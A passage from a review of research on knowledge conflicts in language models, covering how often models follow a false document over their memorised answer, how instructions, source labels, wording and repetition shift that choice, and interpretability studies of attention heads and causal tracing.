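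A ratio below 1 means that the document had more influence than the user. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and it averaged 0.895. This modest preference for the document depended on how detailed the claims were. In half of the tests, the claim only named an answer. In the other half, GPT-4o had written a claim that fitted the question, and its content was the same whether it was attributed to the user or to a document. For these fuller claims, the average ratio was 0.97 on everyday knowledge and 0.99 on mathematics, so the label "document" made hardly any difference.

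Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, strengthened the preference for documents over users. The Llama models' average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so they went from favoring users to favoring documents. Qwen3's fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward deference to authoritative sources, but they didn't test this.

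Most of the models were poor at telling correct claims from wrong ones. When they had answered correctly unaided and were then shown a wrong claim, they kept the correct answer in only 31 to 41 percent of cases on average, depending on the source and the question set. When they had answered wrongly and were shown a correct claim, they adopted it in 78 to 90 percent of cases. Models accepted correct claims somewhat more often than wrong ones, but this is weak evidence that they can judge claims. A model is usually less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, so it would give up the wrong one more easily even if it never assessed the claim.

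The mathematics questions also test memory only in a loose sense, because a model has to calculate the answer to a word problem. Most of the models had to reply with a single letter and no working, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 32 percent right unaided. We can infer little about the facts stored in its weights from how readily it accepted someone else's answer to these questions.

Training could improve the models' judgment. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on all 13 versions of the training questions. The model went from keeping a correct answer against a wrong claim 18 percent of the time to 67 percent, while its rate of accepting correct claims fell from 92 to 65 percent. The gain was larger than the loss, so training did more than make the model reject claims more often, but it now rejected about a third of the corrections it needed.

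### Changing only the instruction

The largest effect in this literature comes from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Jeripity Venkata made 9,970 calls to five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. The "document" was always one false sentence. For example, one question asked who had directed an obscure film, and the sentence named David Nutter instead of the actual director, Gus Trikonis.

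When the input contained only the sentence and the question, Claude gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 97.6 percent. In another condition, the model's own closed-book answer appeared as its earlier turn in the conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The rate fell to 85.1 percent for Claude and 84.0 percent for GPT-5.5, but only to 96.0 percent for Gemini. As in the two-sided test of Xie and colleagues, most models adopted the conflicting answer less often when the input contained their own answer.

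The third experiment used 100 questions and two instructions. The first told the model to answer only from the document, without using prior knowledge, and the second told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. According to the preprint, all five models followed the document in 100 percent of cases under the first instruction and in 6 to 71 percent under the second. These percentages exclude replies that matched neither the false sentence nor the remembered answer. Readers can recover the counts from the preprint's breakdown by popularity.

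| Model, told to use its own knowledge | Published share following the document | Replies following the document, of 100 | Replies matching neither source, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 11 |

The main finding still holds after the correction, because the instruction moved the three closed models from near-total compliance to almost none. But the preprint's statement that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4 percent of the time does not hold, since the counts imply about 61 replies out of 100. The scoring may have missed some remembered answers, because it ignored words of fewer than six letters and so failed to recognize short surnames.

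The other figure, 100 percent under the document-only instruction, seems to clash with *Task Matters*, where GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on contradicting passages under a similar instruction. But the tasks differ in difficulty. To name a film's director after reading a one-sentence statement of who directed it, a model only needs to copy a name, and copying was the one task in which Sun, Bai and Dredze found that conflict did no harm. The passages in their context-only task could require paraphrase or inference, and the model had to choose among four options.

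Jeripity Venkata uses the results to argue that the field's contradictions come from mixing three situations. When the model has only one document, its choice depends on the quality of the text. When its own answer is also under consideration, the choice depends on how well it knows the fact. When the task names the source to use, the choice depends on that instruction. The scheme is sensible, but its claims about earlier work need checking because the reference list contains errors. The entry "Augenstein et al. 2024" carries the identifier of Xie and colleagues' paper, and the finding that the preprint credits to it is also theirs. They found that models accept a lone contrary text but resist when they also see support for their own answer. One of the four contradictions that the preprint sets out to resolve is therefore between Xie and colleagues' own findings. In her keynote, Augenstein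 describes a different experiment, which compares stable facts with facts that change or are in dispute.

The preprint's numbers for the other studies are also unreliable. It reports that the models of 2021 ignored the document 47 percent of the time, but in Longpre and colleagues' results, 47 percent was the share of one reader's replies that adopted the substitute. Its figure of 96 percent for Xie and colleagues' models fits ChatGPT with two contrary passages, while the range across all eight models was 84 to 98 percent. Its claim that the coherence of a text explains the gap between the two studies is plausible, but its own experiments never varied coherence. Xie and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for this claim, since the same models resisted clumsily edited passages and accepted freshly written ones.

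### What to expect from an instruction to answer only from the documents

If the documents state the answer outright, an operator can expect current models to give it nearly always, even when it contradicts what they learned. The five models in the preprint did so, and a different kind of test suggests the same. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine open-weight models turned small sets of data about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the data, sentences from false data scored only 0.05 points lower than sentences from true data. This is partly because the models often couldn't tell that the data was false. Even the best model correctly sorted the data into true, false and invented only 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 33. A few replies did come from memory.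 When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year.

*Don't Pick a Winner* found lower compliance when it gave a model wrong contexts for questions the model could answer without help. An ordinary reader model gave a wrong answer for 20 percent of these contexts and still answered correctly for the other 80 percent. AdaCAD, a method that adjusts the model's word choices to balance context against memory, raised the share of wrong answers to 70 percent. Because the rates range from 20 percent here to almost 100 percent in the preprint, an operator can't assume a single rate and has to measure compliance using the system's own documents and prompt.

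Stricter wording is unlikely to close the gap. Kochelka and colleagues reran their test with an instruction to treat all the data as authoritative and not to correct it, and the average score changed by about a hundredth of a point. Sun, Bai and Dredze tried three instructions of increasing strictness, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Between the weakest and strictest wording, Mistral-7B's score on plausible contradictions fell from 57.8 to 53.9 percent, and OLMo2-7B's average over all conditions fell from 45.2 to 30.8 percent.

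Sun, Bai and Dredze conclude that the wording left their overall pattern intact, but their figures for Mistral contradict this. In the wording experiment, Mistral scored 57.5 percent on contradicting passages and 44.8 percent on agreeing ones in the context-only task with neutral wording. In their main experiment, it scored 28.5 percent on contradicting passages and 65.3 percent on agreeing ones. The size of the effect in small models evidently depends on details of the set-up, so the figures for any one of them deserve little weight.

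Where the instruction does work, it also makes models repeat the documents' errors. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, to rely only on the document or only on the user, it kept a correct answer against a wrong claim less often. With the user as its only source, the rate fell from 45 to 33 percent. Models rarely warn the reader when they repeat an error. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave Llama, Gemma and Qwen models false statements about a country's customs. Among the answers that departed from the documented custom, 82 to 85 percent followed the false one without reservation, and 5 to 14 percent expressed any doubt.

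The instruction to answer only from the documents is least dependable when they don't contain the answer, in which case an obedient model would decline to reply. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages without the necessary information, and the model answered anyway in 45 percent of cases when the question needed one step of reasoning and in 57 percent when it needed several. An operator who finds such an answer can't assume that it came from the model's memory. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage, it gave its remembered answer 10 percent of the time and said it was uncertain 72 percent of the time. The smallest Llama 2 chose an answer from the irrelevant passage 92 percent of the time.

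Memory can also help a model answer questions about documents that do contain the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) builds pairs of documents from the same template, one with real facts and one with fictitious ones, and asks the same questions about both. Models did worse on the fictitious versions. An operator who tests a system only on well-known facts is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will read a new price list or a revised refund policy.

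## Which properties of the fact, the model and the wording change the outcome?

Even on the same task, some memorized facts are harder to override than others, and they are easier to override in some models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) measured both effects with one short prompt: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They counted a reply containing "Warsaw" as memorized and a reply containing "London" as taken from the context.

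The researchers combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 such prompts. They ran the prompts on GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models, and on Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection of 210 million documents. Because the collection is public, they could count how often each country and city appears in it.

The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave its real capital. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, first for the most frequent countries and then, at larger sizes, for rarer ones. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights named the real capital in 43 percent of cases and the false one in 26 percent, a memorization ratio of about 0.62.

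Models also repeated a rare false capital, such as Palikir in Micronesia, more readily than a frequent one, such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for people's names on familiar questions, where models repeated more popular substitutes more often. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that a model that has learned a lot about Beijing has also learned that it is in China. This is a second fact that contradicts the prompt, while a famous person's name creates no such contradiction.

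Yu and colleagues used one kind of fact and one wording, and their largest model had 2.8 billion weights. In September 2026, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller published a replication that used more kinds of fact, more wordings and a wider range of models.

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the capitals test on 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and added five other kinds of fact from ParaConflict, an existing collection of conflicting statements. Their 31 models include GPT-2, Pythia up to 12 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen3 up to 32 billion, and Mistral's Ministral-3 up to 14 billion. Qwen3 and Ministral-3 come in *base* versions, which are trained only to predict text, and post-trained versions.

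The researchers let each model write up to ten tokens and searched the reply for the remembered answer or the false one. As a check, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. The methods agreed closely on how often models gave the remembered answer (correlation 0.98) but less closely for the false answer (0.73), because a written reply can contain a third answer.

The table gives the results by kind of fact. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger model always gives more remembered answers and 0 if size makes no difference.

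| Kind of fact | Prompts | Average share of remembered answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Sport of an athlete | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Official language of a country | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| All six together | | 24% | 0.53 |

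The 2023 finding that larger models rely more on memory holds across a much wider set of models, but unevenly. The effect was strongest in the Qwen3 base models, where the correlation averaged 0.85, and it reversed in Pythia for company headquarters, at −0.56. On capitals, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights gave the remembered answer in about 64 percent of cases, compared with about 34 percent for the 6.9-billion model and 44 percent for the 12-billion one. Yu and colleagues tested Pythia only up to 2.8 billion weights, the size at which its use of memory peaked, so the trend looked steadier than it is.

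Part of the correlation also has nothing to do with conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues asked every model to complete the same facts without a false statement in front. Pythia's overall recall rose from 13 percent at the smallest size to 53 percent at the largest, and the Qwen3 base models went from 28 to 64 percent. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights could not name a single book author, so for them the book-author questions involved no conflict.

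However, models with at least 1.4 billion weights could recall at least 85 percent of capitals and official languages, so a document that gave a different answer did conflict with the model's memory. These two kinds of fact show the weakest correlations with size in the table. The strong correlation for authors and founders therefore probably has more to do with which facts larger models can recall than with how they respond to a document that contradicts their memory.

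### Does a famous fact resist better?

The replication repeated the frequency test on models whose training text is secret. Instead of counts from that text, it used a public estimate of how common each country's name is on the web, in Wikipedia and in news, and sorted the countries into ten groups by this estimate. A model counted as showing the effect if the rank correlation between frequency and memory use was at least 0.3 and memory use was at least 5 points higher for the most frequent group than for the rarest.

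Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. Pythia-12B gave the remembered capital for 10.9 percent of prompts about the rarest countries and 74.5 percent of prompts about the most frequent ones. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed no such effect, going from 11.4 to 9.3 percent. The main text of the paper describes most Ministral-3 versions as following the 2023 pattern, but only three of the nine meet the paper's own criterion.

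Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exceptions. Qwen3 may have seen even rare countries often enough to store them firmly, since it reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Alternatively, the public estimate of frequency may not match Qwen3's training data. A third possibility is that Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital too rarely, in only about 1 percent of cases, for frequency to make a difference. But that can't explain the result for its base version, which gave the remembered capital in about 28 percent of cases, and frequency made just as little difference there.

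The preprint by Jeripity Venkata, which tested five newer models with one-sentence falsehoods, suggests that the effect of a subject's popularity also depends on what else is in the input. When the input held only the false sentence, four of the five models adopted it almost as often for well-known subjects (94.0 to 98.7 percent) as for obscure ones (96.7 to 100 percent). When the input also contained the model's own earlier answer, all five models adopted the falsehood less often for popular subjects. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's Wikipedia page views lowered the odds of adoption by 31 to 40 percent. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate fell from 84.6 percent for obscure subjects to 53.8 percent for well-known ones. A test that shows the model only the false sentence could miss this effect.

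Studies disagree on whether how often a fact changes affects the outcome. Jeripity Venkata counted how often editors had revised the Wikidata entry for each of the 450 subjects, and this count did not predict the outcome once the analysis included popularity. But most of the questions were about authors, directors and genres, which stay the same. The preprint cites Marjanović and colleagues (2024), whose questions included changing and disputed facts, as finding that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did.

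### Post-training pushes in both directions

On average across the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. It lowered the share by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version, which Mistral trained to work through a problem before answering. Individual models changed much more. On book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

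Fouilhé and colleagues obtained these figures by giving every model plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's words from the assistant's, and cutting each reply off after ten tokens. They kept the input identical across versions because a change of format could itself have altered the results. This setup took post-trained models outside the format their post-training had prepared them for and left reasoning models no room to reason. The same models might behave differently in a chat window.

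### A few words at the end of the prompt

The most striking result of the replication comes from changing only the question. The false statement stayed the same, and the researchers tried five endings:

- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Qwen3-14B never favored the real capital with the first ending, but did so in 71.0 percent of cases with the second and 95.0 percent with the last. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1 to 95.2 percent. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the body and appendix support 95. The lower figure resembles the result for the Pythia models alone.

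Fouilhé and colleagues can't yet say which features of language make the endings differ so much. "Of course" usually introduces something that everyone knows, so it may favor the familiar answer, and "I learned that" may favor a new one. The swing was only 6.6 to 16.4 points in GPT-2, but in Pythia it rose from 22.6 points for the smallest model to 89.8 for the largest. A model can only swing between two answers if it has both, so the growth with size may be another sign that larger models know more.

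Irrelevant text also changed the answers. Inserting 128 tokens about plant-cell biology between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. When the biology came first, so that the false statement was directly before the question, the share was 41 percent. If models simply repeated whatever they had read last, the second arrangement should have produced more false answers than the first.

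Outside Pythia, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect. It lowered the share of false answers by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, but raised it by 22.8 points in one of the Reasoning models. The kind of filler also mattered. A list of true statements about the capitals of other countries made nearly all the Pythia models less likely to give the false answer. The context in a RAG system always contains some irrelevant text, so changing the number or length of retrieved passages could change whether the model answers from the context or from memory, even if the relevant passage stayed the same.

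Other changes raised the share of false answers in every model tested. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it raised the share by 1 to 57 percentage points across all 31 models. Repetition was tested only on the Pythia family, where including the false statement a second time raised the share to between 85 and 97 percent at every model size.

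They also negated the statement, to "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model still favored London over Warsaw in 97 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent without the "not". For the largest, the share fell from 51 to 9 percent. The small model was evidently copying the city whatever the sentence claimed about it, so its high score for following the context is weak evidence that it can use a document.

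### Who makes the claim

The name of a retrieved document's source can influence a model's answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?* with two documents that contradict each other about a fictional person, building or organization, so no model could have memorized the answer in training.

In one example, two tables describe a woman named Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. One table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, an invented agency, and the other from a social media user. The model has to choose one of the two dates. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion weights. To isolate the effect of the source, they computed

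$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

where $P(A \mid C)$ is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer when neither table names a source, and $P(A \mid C')$ is the same probability when both do. They showed each pair in both orders, because many models favor whichever table comes first or second.

Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the number was relabeled as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to a big number.

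Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues put one government table against social media claims in three arrangements:

| Social media side | Average shift in preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 points | All models switched to social media |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.04 points | All models switched to social media |
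| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 points | Models stayed with the government |

One table attributed to two witnesses hardly moved the models, while two copies from one witness moved them almost as much as one copy from each of two witnesses. The repeated text made the difference, which fits the effect of a second copy on Pythia. An instruction to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, it cut the shift caused by repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points in a small Gemma 3 model when a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim.

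The experiment was deliberately artificial, with tables instead of prose, a forced choice between two answers and fictional sources. It still complicates the idea that an answer has a single source. Sarah Kim's date of birth can only have come from the context, but the models' preference for a registry over an anonymous account came from training, so the weights influenced which passage supplied the answer.

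### How the claim is put

A speaker can also state the same falsehood in many ways. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced the answer in each, and wrote every false claim in 19 forms, 65,778 sentences in all. The forms vary the grammar ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), the evidence ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"), the certainty or the tone.

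They asked two yes-or-no questions after each claim, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model followed the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They had already asked the same questions without the claim, and kept only facts that the model got right both times. This avoids the problem of the book authors. It also removed two of the 18 models, which knew too little to test. For the remaining 16, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, they calculated

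$$\mathrm{CFR} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

where *C* is the number of replies that followed the claim and *M* the number that kept the remembered fact. This *context-following rate* is the memorization ratio subtracted from one, and it leaves out all other replies in the same way.

Across the 16 models, six forms ranked as more persuasive than chance would predict: talking as if to a child, commands such as "Remember that", formal language, appeals to an authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked as less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of someone's belief, hedged claims and questions. The test compares the forms' ranks, so a significant result shows that a form consistently ranked high or low, but not how many answers changed.

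Some of this order reflects a sensible reading of the prompt. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a reasonable reply. A claim that London "might be" the capital deserves less weight than a flat assertion. It is harder to justify a false claim being more persuasive when the speaker addresses the model as a small child.

The larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than the smaller ones, which agrees with the capitals experiments, while the post-trained Qwen3 models followed them at a high rate at every size. Post-training mostly lowered the rate at which models followed false claims. Du and colleagues suggest that it teaches models to attend more to the text they are given, but that would fit a rise better than a fall. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose rate was 18.1 points higher after post-training.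 In the replication by Fouilhé and colleagues, the same model's share of remembered answers fell after post-training by an average of 23.3 points across the six kinds of fact. The results for this model therefore agree across two studies with very different prompts, though neither study can show what in its training is responsible.

Newer models react to wording too, at least when no memorized answer is at stake. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a conclusion was before and after a new piece of information. If the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower the estimate. The prompt introduced the news with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The 15 configurations tested included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their estimates moved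 in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points, depending on the configuration. In 13 of the 15, the hearsay wording reduced this shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points. These reductions are small compared with the shifts in the capitals test, but here the models had no remembered fact that conflicted with the new information.

### Can a model as such rely on context?

Which of two models relies more on its documents can depend on how the prompt ends. With the question-and-answer ending, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered capital in about 31 percent of cases and Qwen3-14B in about 1 percent, so Qwen3-14B seemed to rely more on the context. With "Of course", the order reversed. Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-2 XL must have stayed far below that, because none of the GPT-2 models moved by more than 16.4 points across the five endings.

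Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. Their evidence on the level of reliance is convincing, though it comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights and from prompts far shorter than those of a working system. Jeripity Venkata's preprint, which includes closed models, supports the same conclusion. Changing only the instruction reduced how often its five models followed a false sentence from nearly always to between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

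Some changes do affect models in the same direction across prompts. A fluent passage supporting a claim made every model in the replication more likely to adopt the claim, and repetition had a similar effect in both studies that tested it. An operator can use these findings to predict the likely effect of a change to a system, but not how often the system will answer from memory. That rate depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of fact, so an airline that has measured it for its own chatbot would have to measure it again after rewording the template or changing how many passages the search returns.

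## What happens inside the model when the two sources compete?

When a model reads the altered passage and answers "Germany", its layers have also processed the word "Taiwan". Researchers who follow both candidates through the layers mostly describe two routes to an answer: a memory route, in which feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject of the question, and a copying route, in which attention heads carry a word from the context to the position where the answer begins. Both routes can be active in the same run, and the answer depends on which candidate has the higher score after the last layer.

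### The two routes, step by step

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the routes mainly in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. A typical input was "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. Their account has three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vectors of the words in the input. The vector at "France" comes to hold information about France, including its capital.
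2. Attention carries the question to the last position, where the answer will begin. The relation ("capital") arrives first and the subject ("France") follows.
3. In the later layers, some heads bring "Paris" to the last position, extracting it from the vector at "France". Others bring "Rome", which they copy from the statement.

In one experiment, researchers set the output of a few neighboring layers to zero and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. Removing early feed-forward layers changed it a lot, and removing late ones hardly changed it. Removing attention had the largest effect in the middle and late layers. The researchers also cut the attention links between the last position and individual words. When the context falsely stated that the capital of France is Rome, "Paris" became more probable without the link to "Rome" and less probable without the link to "France"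 in that statement. The model was using "France" in the false statement to help recall "Paris", so a document can help a model recall a fact that the document contradicts.

Jin and colleagues then gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming Paris and one naming Rome. The model chose the remembered capital 97.6 percent of the time. But the links that mattered had changed, and the model now copied "Paris" from the supporting statement instead of extracting it from "France". The behavioral tests with passages on both sides could not show whether a remembered answer came from the weights or from the supporting passage. In this small model, the word came from the context, although the preference for that statement presumably came from memory.

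Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used the logit lens to track two competing answers through the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2. Their 10,000 prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here "Google" comes from the prompt and "Apple" from the model's memory. In the early layers, "Apple" showed up most strongly at the position of "iPhone", and "Google" at the position of "Google" itself. At the last position, the scores of both rose from layer to layer. "Google" pulled ahead after the fifth layer and finished ahead in 96 percent of prompts, mostly because of what the attention layers added. The 96 percent doesn't measure how readily the model follows a document, since the word "Redefine" is practically an instruction to use the new claim.

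### Causal tracing

Setting a layer to zero can damage much else in the model. *Causal tracing*, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, works the other way round. It damages the input and then tests which single repair brings the answer back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save every activation.
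2. Add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The answer "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one activation with its saved value from the first run. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The *indirect effect* of an activation *h* on the answer *y* is

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P(y\mid \text{noisy input},\ h\ \text{restored})-P(y\mid \text{noisy input})$$

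If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.3, the effect of that activation is 0.2. Researchers repeat this measurement for every layer and token position and average the results over many prompts to find where the model holds information that matters for the answer.

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, used causal tracing to test whether a model still recalls a fact when a document supplies it. They gave simple factual prompts to Meta's Llama-2 7B (2023) and Microsoft's smaller Phi-2. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a short document that contained the answer exactly once. In Llama-2 without a document, restoring the output of the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had an effect of 0.2, which marks that position as a main site of recall. With the document, the effect fell to 0.0375 (both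 figures are averages over 50 prompts). Phi-2 showed a similar drop, and the researchers concluded that the models hardly used their parametric memory when a document was present.

The experiment is valuable because its documents gave the true answer, so it covers the ordinary case in which context and memory agree. But the two figures come from different tests. The researchers added noise only to the subject when there was no document, but to both the subject and the whole document when there was one, so the document was still garbled when they restored the activation. Part of the drop may come from the garbling rather than from the model not using its memory.

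A second experiment left the input intact and cut attention links. Cutting the link from the subject in the question to the last position lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 percent in both models. Cutting the link from the answer word in the document lowered it by up to 20 percent in Llama-2 and 25 percent in Phi-2. This supports the view that the document mattered more than the question's subject. But at least three quarters of the probability remained, so the answer could still reach the last position through other words in the document, other layers or memory. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test post-trained models, and their documents were short and clean.

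### What decides between copying and recall?

Before copying, a model would need some way to determine whether a document is about the question at all. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied this in ATLAS, whose developers trained a language model together with its search program. ATLAS has an *encoder*, which reads the question and documents, and a *decoder*, which writes the answer. For the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", small changes in the context switched the answer back and forth:

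| City in the context | What the context says about it | Answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Sweden's official capital from 1634 | Stockholm (0.84) |
| Milan | Sweden's official capital from 1634 | Milan (0.95) |
| Milan | Well known in Sweden from 1634 | Milan (0.98) |
| Milan | Well known from 1634, with no country named | Stockholm (0.67) |
| Milan | The capital from 1634, with no country named | Stockholm (0.51) |
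| Milan | Italy's official capital from 1634 | Stockholm (0.64) |

ATLAS copied "Milan" only when the sentence mentioned Sweden. It copied the name with slightly more confidence from the sentence that calls Milan well known in Sweden than from the one that calls it the capital. In these examples, the model seems to have treated a sentence as relevant if it named the right country, regardless of what it said about Milan.

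For the systematic tests, Farahani and Johansson kept questions that the model answered correctly both with and without a document. Their measure of the outcome was

$$Y=\log\frac{P(\text{planted answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

which rises as the model leans toward the planted answer. In their first experiment, they compared runs with the true and the planted answer in the context, then moved single activations from one run to the other. Nearly all of the effect on *Y* came from activations at the answer word. The rest of the context had almost none.

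Their second experiment kept the planted answer in the context and added noise to the context's subject ("Sweden") or relation ("the official capital of"). Restoring activations at those words moved the model back toward the planted answer. The subject and relation contributed about equally on average, although the examples about Milan might suggest that the subject matters more. Both mattered most in the early layers, and the effect moved to the answer word in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this as the model checking whether the context is relevant and, if it is, copying the answer from it.

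In ATLAS, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model contributed more than attention did to passing the copied word on to the decoder. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers translate the word from the encoder's representation into one that the decoder can use. Counting all feed-forward activity as memory would therefore be a mistake for this model. They acknowledge that the pattern may not carry over to ordinary chat models, which have no separate encoder and usually aren't trained together with a search program.

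### Do attention heads specialize in one source?

If the memory route and the copying route each had their own attention heads, a researcher could tell the source of an answer by checking which heads were active. Three of the early studies found evidence for such heads.

Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to single heads to see how much each one raised the score of "Warsaw" compared with that of "London". From the 384 heads in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, they picked one in layer 15 that most consistently promoted memorized capitals, and one in layer 19 that promoted the capital in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of the memory head by −0.7, which reverses its contribution. The model now gave the false capital in 88 percent of cases and the real capital in only 4 percent. Making the model give the real capital was harder. The memory head promoted geographical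 words in general, and the researchers cautioned that it may do more than recall capitals.

Jin and colleagues ranked all 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL separately for the remembered answer and the answer in the context. They called the top 5 percent for the remembered answer *memory heads* and the top 5 percent for the answer in the context *context heads*. Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the average share of remembered capitals in eight models from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off the heads that worked against the context raised the share of answers that matched the context from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads selected using capitals also affected answers about other facts, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 42.2 to 74.4 percent for official languages, but only from 37.2 to 50.9 percent for another set of facts about countries.

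Ortu and colleagues also found heads that favored one answer, but they explained the memory route differently. All the influential heads attended to the planted word, "Google", whichever answer they favored. Heads that favored "Apple" helped it mainly by lowering the score of "Google". A remembered answer may therefore win because some heads suppress copying, without any head retrieving the fact.

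Evidence from recall without any conflict also suggests that the two kinds of head overlap. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that carries a country's name to the last position and, through its own weights, maps many countries to their capitals, so attention can do part of the recall. Another head is active both in factual recall and in tasks that depend only on the prompt, and it seems to amplify whichever answer is already ahead.

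The results also depend on the model. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialization among attention heads in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

### Heads that switch sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea of specialized heads. Earlier work had identified these heads using a single kind of false claim, usually one sentence. The paper tested Gemma-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers, on the same questions about capitals with no false claim, with a one-sentence false claim, and with a coherent paragraph supporting the false claim.

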